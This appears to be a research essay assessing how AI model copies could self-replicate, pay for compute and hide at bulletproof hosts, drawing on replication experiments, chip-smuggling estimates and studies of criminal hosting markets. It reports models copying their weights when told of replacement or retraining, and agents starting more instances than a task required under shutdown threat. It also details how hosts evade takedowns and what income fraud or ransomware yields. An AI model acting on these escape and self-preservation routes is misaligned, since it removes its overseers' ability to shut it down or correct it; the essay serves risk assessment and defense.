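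华尔街见闻 reports that GLM-5.2 did the searching and copying, but the model it installed on the devices was Llama 3.1-8B, which is much smaller. The installed models were therefore not copies of GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 was running elsewhere, cutting it off would have stopped the spread. A criminal who built a worm this way would still need a haven for GLM-5.2, which is too big to run on a TV box.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the critics publicly, but its researchers had already conceded much of the criticism. They called their evaluations simplified. According to Saxton, they also said that the open port makes the results an upper bound, and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

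The forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 on Anthropic's test within months is harder to dismiss than the headline. Larger models used to be much better at replicating. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier report from the Shanghai laboratory where Zhang and colleagues work, gives replication rates of 0%, 40% and 100% for Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In Palisade's tests, however, the newer Qwen3.6-27B did better than the older Qwen3.5-122B, which is more than four times its size. That result is consistent with the forecast. But Anthropic's test had open ports and only eight targets, so matching GLM-5.2 on it would be limited evidence of what a small model could do on the open internet.

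Hardware is a further obstacle. In the TV-box test, each box held only two of the model's layers, so a single copy would need about 15 infected boxes, all connected, plus spares for the ones that owners unplug. Smaller models avoid this problem but are less reliable. Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a household computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second. When told to control only three listed devices, it produced a command for a garage light that was not on the list. Saxton thought the version with 4 billion parameters would probably have passed that check, but it needed more memory than the computer had available.

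The expected doubling time gives a rough idea of how fast people would have to respond. If a population doubles every three days when nobody interferes, it grows by about 0.23 copies per copy per day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). To shrink the population, defenders would have to remove copies faster than that, so the average copy could last no more than about four days. Few people check their TV box for malware that often. Internet providers might notice sooner, because TV boxes rarely send files as large as a model, which takes up several gigabytes.

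AI copies running on household devices would have little computing power for their number. 华尔街见闻 reports the researchers' calculation for Kimwolf, a botnet that held more than two million devices at its peak. With 15 devices per copy, it could run about 133,000 copies, which together would produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. (The speed measured on the TV boxes would give only about 52,000, so the estimate presumably assumes more efficient use.) Five ordinary servers with eight of those chips each could do the same work. The commenter in the earlier debate who rented three eight-chip machines without an identity check had perhaps half the computing power of the whole botnet. Even a small haven would be valuable to a copy that needs to run quickly, although five servers are far easier to disconnect than two million TV boxes.

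### Whether models copy themselves unasked

Most of these agents tried to copy themselves because a researcher had told them to. Zhang and colleagues tested what agents do without that instruction. They put 21 models in charge of a service on a cluster of computers and ran each model ten times in each of two situations. In one, requests piled up and the agent had to bring the load back to normal. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The researchers recorded the overuse rate, the share of trials in which an agent started more instances of itself than the task required.

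Zhang and colleagues found a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication in more than half of the models they tested. Under heavy load, Qwen2.5-72B replicated excessively in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in none, although both replicated successfully every time. Under threat of shutdown, Claude Sonnet 4 replicated excessively in 90% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. A model's inclination to copy itself seems to depend heavily on its situation, and is poorly predicted by its success rate when told to replicate.

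This is weaker evidence of a drive to survive than it sounds. The agents' job was to keep a service running, and a human administrator might also start a few instances too many. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers, so their new instances contained no weights. The number of trials was also small. When the researchers forbade OpenAI's o4-mini to use the cluster's resources, it replicated in two trials out of ten, and when they added a threat of shutdown, it replicated in three. They read the increase as a sign that self-preservation can override a constraint, but the difference is only one trial.

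The finding that reasoning makes models more restrained is also uncertain. Under heavy load, Qwen3-32B overused in 80% of trials when it reasoned first and in 100% when it did not. Under threat of shutdown the figures were 70% with reasoning and 40% without, which points the other way. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless give the version without reasoning the higher risk score, 0.85 against 0.70. They define the score as

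*risk = replication success × (0.5 × overuse rate + 0.5 × scaled number of copies)*

where the scaled number of copies is always below one. With a success rate of 100% and an overuse rate of 40%, the score cannot exceed 0.70, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

Air and colleagues also summarize evidence on whether models are inclined to copy themselves. The AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as capability rose. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told that they would be replaced. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.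 Current models therefore seem able to form an intention to copy themselves in special circumstances, but they do not routinely show it.

A model that escapes from its developer must have leaving as a goal, or have some other goal that leaving would serve. Someone who runs stolen weights or releases a downloaded model can put the instruction to copy itself in the prompt, as Palisade's researchers did. The experiments on capability are therefore the most relevant to copies that people set loose.

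### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments required a copy to pay for its own computing. The researchers supplied the machines and paid for the electricity, and agents stole computing power only inside test networks. RepliBench covers obtaining resources, but as a set of separate tasks. Air and colleagues estimate that a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would need to earn a small amount every day. Being able to install a model does not show that an agent can find paying customers or run a fraud without getting caught.

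No agent in these studies had to rent from a host that ignores complaints. An agent that did would have to find such a host, decide whether the seller was honest, pay in a form the seller accepted, and get hold of a machine with the right chips. It would have no court to turn to if the seller kept the money and delivered nothing. Palisade's agents did not have to take any of these steps, because they took their logins from servers that the researchers had set up for them.

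The largest gap in these experiments is whether copies can survive attempts to remove them. Guan and colleagues treated the victim as a passive observer, and Palisade's researchers stopped their chain of copies while the last one was still working. The closest thing to a takedown was the automatic process in the shutdown tests by Zhang and colleagues. It acted only on the original service, so an agent could escape by setting up a separate one, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in seven of ten trials. A human administrator could have found the new service in the cluster's list of services and deleted it.

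## Estimates of what a copy costs and how much hardware havens hold

Outside a laboratory, a copy would have to rent enough memory to run its model, earn the rent, and find an owner of suitable chips who would accept it as a customer. Estimates of memory and rent are fairly reliable, but those of income and of the hardware inside havens are much weaker.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the number of bytes per parameter, and a byte is eight bits. Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter, and users can compress them to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of quality. The copy of Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's experiments used just under 8 bits per parameter and took up 119 gigabytes. At 16 bits, it would have taken up 244 gigabytes. Air and colleagues ran the 119-gigabyte copy on two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes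 each, which left about 41 gigabytes free.

A running model needs that space as working memory. For every token it has read or written, it stores two lists of numbers in each of its layers:

*working memory per token = 2 × layers × numbers per list × bytes per number*

A hypothetical model with 60 layers that stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, needs about a quarter of a megabyte of working memory per token. An agent that keeps 100,000 tokens of instructions, notes and results in context therefore needs about 25 gigabytes. Several agents can share one set of weights if there is enough working memory for each of them.

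A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits, about the size Barnett gives for the top open models, needs 13 H100s just to hold its weights. Data-center servers usually have eight chips each, so a copy would rent two servers, leaving 280 gigabytes of memory free. That is enough for 11 agents like the one above, if the model needs the same working memory per token. Newer chips have more memory, so eight H200s (141 gigabytes each) or four B300s (288 gigabytes each) could also run the model.

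### Rent in late 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 for 30 days (720 hours). The table uses the 28 November prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which are $2.95 an hour for an H100, $6.88 for an H200 and $10.85 for a B300. For the workstation card, it uses the typical rates that overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collected from two rental sites on 14 November.

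| Model | Weights | Hardware | Rent for 720 hours | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits | 54 GB | One 96 GB workstation card | About $1,000 | $34 |
| 122 billion, 4 bits | 61 GB | One 96 GB workstation card | About $1,000 | $34 |
| 122 billion, 8 bits | 122 GB | Two H100s | $4,250 | $142 |
| 1 trillion, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | Four B300s | $31,200 | $1,040 |
| 1 trillion, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | Sixteen H100s | $34,000 | $1,130 |
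| 1 trillion, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | Eight H200s | $39,600 | $1,320 |

Compressing the 122-billion-parameter model from 8 bits to 4 cuts the cost of renting hardware to run it by about three quarters, because it then fits on a single card cheaper than an H100.

These prices can change a lot within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that capacity without a contract had sold out. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported $3.28 in early September, up 22% in a month. Prices also differ between sellers. In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reported that the cloud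 company Nebius raised its price to $4.50 that month. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, advertises H100s on the crypto-paid Akash Network at $2.73 and gives a range of $2 to $12 for the whole market. A copy without a contract or a credit history would probably pay more than the averages in the table.

### What a copy would have to earn

Let *R* be the rent per hour and *u* the share of hours in which the copy has paid work. It breaks even if each working hour brings in

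*w = R / u*

If two H100s rent for a total of $5.90 an hour, a copy running on them must earn that much an hour to cover the rent if it works all the time, or $23.60 per hour worked if it finds work a quarter of the time.

Legal work might not pay that much. If AI companies sold an hour of output from the same two chips for 20% more than the ordinary rent, they would charge $7.08. A copy that charged the same price but paid a bulletproof host double the ordinary rent would lose $4.72 an hour, even if it always had customers.

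Measured incomes from crime vary widely. In 2008, Chris Kanich and colleagues at the University of California infiltrated the Storm botnet and counted how many spam recipients tried to buy the advertised drugs. Nearly 350 million emails over 26 days led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88, or about $105 a day. That is three times the daily cost of the workstation card but less than the daily cost of two H100s. The figure is revenue before the drug seller's share, and hijacked computers sent the emails for free. The researchers saw only a small part of the botnet and estimated that the whole botnet might bring in $7,000 a day, enough to pay for about six copies of a trillion-parameter model.

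Extortion pays far better when it works. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, put the median ransom payment at about $110,000 in the last quarter of 2024. One such payment would rent two H100s for more than two years, or sixteen for about three months. But most victims in Coveware's cases refused to pay, and gangs have to share the proceeds with partners and money launderers. A copy funded by ransoms would need savings to cover the months between payments.

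These figures come from human criminals, so they show that the money exists but are weak evidence of whether an AI system could get it. By these figures, a copy of a small model could break even with one modestly successful fraud, while a copy of a trillion-parameter model would need the income of a serious criminal business.

A host that ignores complaints can be worth a higher price. If an ordinary host charges a month's rent in advance for two H100s and closes the account after ten days, the copy pays $425 per day of use. A bulletproof host that charged three times as much but left the account open all month would cost the same per day. With hourly billing this advantage mostly disappears, because a copy that loses its account loses little money.

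Having to pay rent in advance would also slow copying. A copy that earns $284 a day on hardware that rents for $142 a day needs 30 days to save a month's rent for a successor. In the earlier model of copying and removal, that gives a copying rate *b* of about 0.03 a day, far lower than the replication times in Palisade's tests would suggest. Copies that steal computing power or pay by the hour avoid this limit.

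### What bulletproof hosts have to rent out

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI processors at bulletproof hosts. Most of what is known about these firms concerns ordinary servers and internet addresses, which are all their usual customers need.

The economics also suggest that bulletproof hosts own few data-center chips. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. A server with eight H100s would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and police could seize it in a raid. Its owner could earn about $17,000 a month, with much less risk, by renting it to legal customers at November prices. A bulletproof host would have to charge considerably more to make criminal customers worthwhile.

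This reasoning has two weak points. A host can rent chips from a legal provider and sublet them, which requires no capital, although the provider can cut the host off. A host can also put a gaming card costing a few thousand dollars into an ordinary server, which would be enough to run a small model.

### AI chips by country

Epoch AI estimates each country's share of AI computing power from customs records and domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

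Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the H100's number. This measures speed, but a copy first needs enough memory. An older A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but counts as less than a third of one, and an H200 counts as one H100 although it has 76% more memory. Figures in H100-equivalents can therefore understate how many copies a country's chips could hold, especially where many of the chips are old.

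ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total combines legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million inside the country. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location doesn't show who is using it, since many of these systems are available remotely.

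The public evidence for Russia is a handful of trade records. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August. Each server of that type holds eight AI chips, so the shipments may have contained nearly 8,900 chips. That many could hold about 4,400 copies of the 122-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, or 555 copies of a trillion-parameter model. No comparable figure seems to be public for Iran or North Korea.

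A country with even a tiny share of the world's AI chips could run many copies. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so a country with 0.1% of them would have 20,000. But owners of chips in a permissive jurisdiction may not rent them to strangers. Those who got chips past sanctions probably wanted to use them themselves, and the Chinese state closely watches the companies that run large data centers.

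### Smuggled chips

Estimates of chip smuggling show how well governments can keep chips out of a country that wants them. Nearly all of these estimates are about China, which American export controls have cut off from the most advanced chips since 2022.

The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It extrapolated from known cases by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each.

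Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It approaches the number from two directions:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduces this for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. The median is 530,000.
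- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling somewhere between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. The median is 700,000.

The first calculation depends heavily on two cases. About half of the reported total comes from the case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom US prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, and another 40% comes from the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly say that only $510 million worth of servers reached China, and the evidence on Megaspeed is that chips seem to be missing from its data centers. The assumed detection rate matters even more. If only 10% of diversion came to light, the true total would be eight times as high as if 80% did, and Epoch AI says there isn't enough evidence to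 tell which is closer.

ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's second calculation also borrows from CNAS, so neither is fully independent support. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Goods that pass through a third port can produce such a gap without smuggling, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

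Together, the estimates make it very likely that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips despite a determined US effort to stop them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that routes through universities and Southeast Asia were still open in September 2026. In late November, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, which may close some of these routes.

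A host in a sanctioned state could presumably buy chips through similar channels. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the host passed the whole markup on to renters, two H100s would cost up to $8,500 a month.

### Whether scarce chips set a limit

Scarce hardware could keep the problem small whatever the havens do. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, none of them a haven, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Old chips are also still too expensive for marginal hosts. Rent for the H100, which came out in 2022, has risen because companies that can't get newer chips are renting it instead.

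But the supply is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, newly added computing capacity doubles every nine months, and Barnett notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is rising fast. Barnett also cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, though this doesn't translate directly into less memory for running one. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model outdid one more than four times its size, which is better evidence that models of a given ability are getting smaller.

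At 4 bits per parameter, that smaller model's weights take up 13.5 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. Air and colleagues cite an Epoch AI threshold of 40 billion parameters for the largest model such a card can run. Governments do not track gaming cards, and people in every permissive jurisdiction own them. A shortage of data-center chips therefore does not limit the survival of models this size, though a small model may be worse at earning money and staying hidden.

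For large populations of large models the limit is real. The costs below use the November prices.

| Population | 27 billion parameters, one workstation card each | 1 trillion parameters, sixteen H100s each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 copies | 10 cards, $10,000 a month | 160 chips, $340,000 a month |
| 10,000 copies | 10,000 cards, $10 million a month | 160,000 chips, $340 million a month |

Ten copies of either model could fit in one small data center. Ten thousand copies of the larger model would need about a quarter of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in two years. They would also need the electricity to run that hardware and more income than almost any criminal group has ever had. Even all the smuggled chips together would not match a leading AI company's computing power for long. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares 450,000 smuggled chips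 to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

The scarcity of chips therefore limits harms that require a lot of computing, such as training a stronger successor or doing the work of a large company. It offers less protection against harms that depend on skill, because a single copy that was good at breaking into hospital networks could do serious damage while running on two rented chips.

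## Measurements of the bulletproof hosting market

Most bulletproof hosts own little of what they rent out. Lawful firms supply their internet addresses, connections and often servers, usually without knowing who the final customers are. Early hosts such as McColo ran their own networks, and were easy to identify because so much abuse came from one company's addresses. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021), a study of the host in the German bunker, calls such hosts monolithic. Many later hosts are "agile", meaning they rent from legitimate providers and mix their customers with honest ones.

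### How a bulletproof host operates

A host first needs a company that can sign contracts. Arnold (2026) writes in the Spamhaus article *Bulletproof Hosting* that registering one is fairly easy. Hosts used to prefer Belize, Panama or the Seychelles, but some now set up shell companies in the United Kingdom and certain US states, which look less suspicious.

The host also needs internet addresses. Most servers still use the older type, IPv4, and the regional registries that assign these addresses have long waiting lists, so a new host usually leases them from a broker. It can then register an autonomous system (a network with its own number, which other networks use to direct traffic) and buy a connection from an upstream provider. Data centers also sell connections through their own networks, but these often reveal where the servers are, so bulletproof hosts try to avoid them.

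Some bulletproof hosts put their own servers in rented data-center space, while others resell servers that belong to ordinary hosting companies. Alrwais, Liao and colleagues tested how closely two such companies check their resellers (*Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, 2017). They gave a false name and address but a working phone number, and within days had servers for $79 and $215 a month. One company confirmed the number by text message, and the other made a phone call that was mostly a sales pitch. Many cheaper providers also leave complaints to their resellers, so a complaint about a criminal customer can end up with the bulletproof host.

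Bulletproof hosts find customers on criminal forums or Telegram. Many advertisements name the country where the equipment is located, according to the security firm TrendAI. Operators commonly keep few useful logs.

When a complaint arrives, the host may ignore it or forward it to the customer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) reports that Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host whose web domain US authorities seized in October 2026, boasted that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". If a customer's address is blacklisted, the host can move the customer to a new one, as happened with three of the services that Alrwais and colleagues bought. Virtualine also advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of a police request, under which it would move the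 customer's server to another shell company and switch it back on.

The host therefore handles sales and complaints, while lawful firms provide almost everything else, and any of them can refuse service. A host can avoid these firms by selling space on hacked machines. Trend Micro notes that such hosts are highly resistant to complaints, but a customer can lose a machine whenever its owner notices the hack.

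### The MaxiDed records

The best internal data on the business comes from MaxiDed, a host registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica. Dutch and Thai police seized its servers in May 2018, and *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyzed more than seven years of its records. Two of the researchers worked for the Dutch police. They found the database consistent with what a police wiretap had collected over more than two years.

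MaxiDed was a marketplace where fourteen outside merchants listed servers that belonged to ordinary hosting companies. The merchants added a markup and ticked boxes for the kinds of abuse they would allow. When a customer paid, the merchant ordered the server from the hosting company. MaxiDed kept 20% of the sale, and the customer never learned that a merchant was involved.

The merchants offered 56,113 server packages over the years, of which 14,931 openly allowed abuse. Customers bought only about a fifth of these, so a shortage of customers limited the business more than a shortage of servers. The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-allowing servers, but the merchants had hundreds of others to turn to. Two merchants listed 89% of the abuse-allowing packages and made most of the sales. (Noroozian and colleagues give their share of sales as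 70% in one passage and 94% in another.)

MaxiDed made surprisingly little money. From 2011 to 2018, it took in $3.4 million from 6,782 paying customers and had about $280,000 left after recorded costs, which did not include staff, offices or equipment. Recorded costs 9% higher would have erased that margin, and MaxiDed lost money in 2017 and 2018. But its owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that was a major distributor of child sexual abuse material and made $4.4 million in profit. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed and left about $400,000 in bills unpaid. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that the owners may have valued MaxiDed mainly as a source of cheap servers.

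Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut a server down. The table shows how prices and leases varied with the riskiest use a package allowed.

| Riskiest permitted use | Median monthly price | Median lease | Leases that ended early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pornography | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
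| Private networks and download servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Spam tools, gambling, counterfeit drugs | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning other networks | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Faking the source of traffic | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

Hosting companies ended about 20% of the abuse-allowing leases early, compared with 16% of the others. Customers who paid extra therefore got permission for abuse and help replacing a lost server, but not a server that was especially hard to shut down. The comparison is a little unfair to MaxiDed, since customers with abuse-allowing packages presumably caused more complaints. Noroozian and colleagues consider "bulletproof" a misleading name for this kind of business and prefer "agile abuse enabler". Even so, most abusive servers ran for their whole lease on ordinary companies' equipment.

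When police closed MaxiDed, it listed 2,921 packages that allowed abuse, while none of the five similar hosts that the researchers compared it with listed more than 55. MaxiDed advertised on the open web and served many people who wanted to share pirated films. Hosts that accept only known criminals may charge more and protect their customers better, but no one has published comparable records from one.

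### Detecting hosts from outside

Without seized records, researchers have to infer from public data who runs a server. A provider that hands a block of addresses to a reseller is supposed to record this in a public registry. Alrwais and colleagues examined 25 snapshots of these registries, taken between December 2015 and August 2016. They described each block by 14 features, such as its age, the share of its addresses in use, and how quickly domain names came and went. They then trained a machine-learning program to separate 891 blocks that Spamhaus had linked to criminals from 818 that belonged to leading hosting companies.

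In cross-validation, where the researchers trained the program on part of this data and tested it on the rest, it found 98% of the malicious blocks, and only 1.5% of the blocks it flagged were innocent. It did much worse on a harder test, flagging only a third of the 21 blocks where bulletproof hosts had placed the researchers' own purchases. Some of those blocks probably held mostly honest customers (one belonged to Amazon), but the method was meant to expose bulletproof hosts that hide among such customers.

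Across the internet, the program flagged 39,000 blocks in 3,200 networks. Fifty of those networks held more than half of the flagged blocks. AT&T had the fifth-most flagged blocks, but they were only 0.06% of its total. Blocking whole networks would therefore shut out many honest customers.

The program was also slow. It needed about 130 days on average to gather enough evidence against a new block, while the blocks that providers withdrew had lasted about 120 days. A host that changed blocks often could leave one before the program flagged it.

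The MaxiDed records also showed that the public registry often omits resellers. Noroozian and colleagues checked ten servers at each of 22 reputable hosting companies and found a reseller listed only 24% of the time, and none of the entries named MaxiDed. The figure of 39,000 blocks is therefore a poor measure of the market's size, because it includes some legitimate blocks and leaves out hosts that buy servers the way MaxiDed's merchants did.

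An AI copy would be even harder to find this way. The researchers considered only blocks that hosted more than ten domain names, because criminals use domain names to bring victims to their sites. A copy that rents a server to run a model doesn't need a domain name.

### The market in 2026

The market has since become more fragmented. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes how sanctions, arrests and a sudden outage weakened the established hosts between July 2025 and July 2026. One of the best known was "yalishanda", the online name of Alexander Volosovik, who ran Media Land. In April 2026 his service failed for several days, and a major criminal forum banned him after a customer complained. Another established host, "ccweb", appears to have stopped selling to the public. Former resellers and new firms, one of which charges $80 per domain name, are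 competing for the established hosts' customers.

Volosovik's service used a technique called fast flux, which keeps changing the addresses through which visitors reach a site. The visible addresses belong to cheap relay servers, and the server that does the real work stays hidden behind them. Intel 471 found relays at 19 hosting companies. It then followed 2,240 customer domains that had been active before the outage:

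| Status in June 2026 | Domains | Share of the original 2,240 |
|---|---|---|
| Active on Volosovik's known infrastructure | 1,156 | 52% |
| Active elsewhere | 283 | 13% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

Intel 471 emphasizes that about 80% of the active domains were still on the old infrastructure, and concludes that the disruption was only partly effective. As a share of the original 801 domains, the figure is 52%, which makes the disruption look more serious. But phishing sites often last only days or weeks, so many of the 801 might have disappeared anyway. Estimating how many disappeared because of the disruption would require a comparison with similar domains at an undisturbed host.

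The largest group of customers who did move (84 domains) went to Cloudflare, a mainstream American company, and others went to Amazon and DigitalOcean. Evidently, some criminals would rather risk detection at an ordinary provider than trust another underground one.

TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, tracks dozens of bulletproof hosts. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine received almost a fifth of the money from illicit sources that went to these hosts from January to late October 2026, though it was not among the largest hosts by total payments. A Russian drug marketplace accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments that TRM could attribute to Virtualine's customers and other counterparties, a sextortion scheme for nearly 17%, and ransomware for nearly 5%.

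These percentages depend on TRM's judgment of who controls each cryptocurrency wallet, which outsiders can't easily check. A new customer with a fresh wallet and no known crimes would not count as illicit, and an AI copy might look like such a customer at first. The figures also cover only the hosts that TRM knows about.

Intel 471 sells information about cybercriminals and TRM sells tracing services, so both benefit if customers believe that the threat is serious and persistent. This doesn't discredit their counts, but it is a reason to be careful with their interpretations, such as the choice to highlight 80% over 52%. Neither company has published a host's full accounts and a record of how long its servers lasted, as the MaxiDed study did.

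### Spamhaus's case for pressing the suppliers

Arnold argues that going after one host at a time does not address the underlying problem. Spamhaus prefers to put pressure on address brokers and connection providers, because hosts with their own networks need them and have a limited number to choose from. If a broker or provider repeatedly serves bulletproof hosts or ignores reports about them, Spamhaus adds the supplier's networks to its blocklist, which also hurts the supplier's honest customers.

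Arnold says that even the most stubborn suppliers eventually give in, and Spamhaus has, by his account, seen criminals warn each other away from certain suppliers. The remaining hosts cluster around fewer suppliers, which makes new hosts easier to spot. But the article doesn't count the suppliers that changed their behavior, and Spamhaus is judging its own method. Arnold also describes how suppliers resist. Some brokers lease blocklisted addresses to unsuspecting legitimate customers, apparently to force Spamhaus to remove the listing. Others set up decoy internet providers to keep serving bulletproof hosts while protecting their main brand.

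The MaxiDed records suggest a limit to this approach. MaxiDed had no addresses or network of its own, so it needed no broker. Noroozian and colleagues thought pressure on suppliers would probably fail because the merchants had so many alternatives. They saw more promise in raising the host's costs or closing the whole marketplace. The two positions are compatible if they concern different businesses. Pressure on brokers can hurt a host that runs its own network, but it does little to a marketplace that resells other companies' servers unless those companies check their customers better.

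Data-center chips come from far fewer sellers than ordinary servers do, so pressure on suppliers could work better against copies of large models than it would have against MaxiDed.

### What an AI customer would get

Bulletproof hosting would be very cheap for an agent that rents its model from an AI company. The median virtual server at MaxiDed that allowed abuse cost $35 a month. The median dedicated server that allowed abuse cost $146 a month, 54% more than the median for those that did not. If the same markup applied to two H100s at November 2026 prices, the rent would rise from $4,250 to about $6,500 a month. The copy in the earlier example would then lose about $2 an hour if it matched the prices of legal competitors.

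The true markup could easily be higher. MaxiDed's merchants had more servers than they could sell, but data-center chips are scarce. Sellers who promise real protection also charge more. Alrwais and colleagues found that virtual servers for botnets cost $250 a month on average, and one host quoted them $650 for a dedicated server with protection against Spamhaus.

Renting enough hardware to run a large model would also be conspicuous. MaxiDed's revenue from all its customers averaged about $38,000 a month. Sixteen H100s, enough for a copy of a trillion-parameter model, rent for $34,000 a month before any markup. If a merchant suddenly ordered that much equipment, the company that owned it would probably scrutinize the order more closely.

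Most customers signed leases of one to three months, and those with the riskiest uses chose the shortest. Short leases suit an AI copy that expects to lose its server. If a copy rented two H100s for a month at the higher rent and lost them six days early, it would waste about $1,300. If that happened in 19% of leases, the average cost would rise by about $250 a month, which is small next to the rent.

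**Reliability.** The table of leases also gives a rough estimate of how long a server might last if the customer kept renewing it. If the risk of a shutdown were the same every day,

*average life = lease length / −ln(1 − share of leases that ended early)*

This gives a life of about 146 days for servers that faked the source of traffic and 275 days for those that scanned other networks. Both estimates are probably too high, because customers who lost a server usually lost only the last few days of the lease, which suggests the risk grew as complaints accumulated. Still, a life of several months would give copies a large advantage in the earlier model of copying and removal.

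A customer can also stay online after losing a server. Domains that Alrwais and colleagues saw moving between flagged blocks lasted an average of 6.7 months across three blocks. That average excludes domains that disappeared before they could move. Moving a website is also easier than moving a large model, which needs another machine with the right chips.

If the host fails, however, all of its customers are affected at once, so ten copies at ten unrelated providers would be safer than ten at Virtualine.

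**Bandwidth** is unlikely to be a problem, although neither academic study measured it. The 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's experiments would take about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, or under three hours at a tenth of that speed. After that, a copy mostly sends and receives text. Many of MaxiDed's customers streamed video or shared large files, which uses far more bandwidth.

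**Cheating** by the host is a more serious risk. When one MaxiDed customer's server went down after complaints, the host demanded a $300 "abuse fee" to restore it, about two months' rent for a typical machine, even though the customer had said in advance what the server was for. Forums discipline hosts to some extent, as Volosovik's ban shows, but an AI copy without an established name there would have little influence. The copy would also have more to lose than most customers. Whoever controls a machine can usually read what is on it, so a dishonest host or hosting company could steal the copy's money and passwords and the model itself.

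Getting accepted as a customer may become harder. One Russian seller asked Alrwais and colleagues how they had heard of the service and why they didn't speak Russian, then refunded their bitcoin and refused to deal with them. A language model could easily speak Russian, but it would find it harder to get an established criminal to vouch for it, and Intel 471 expects more of the older hosts to accept customers only by referral. Newer hosts need business and are probably less selective, but Intel 471 expects their services to be less robust and less secure.

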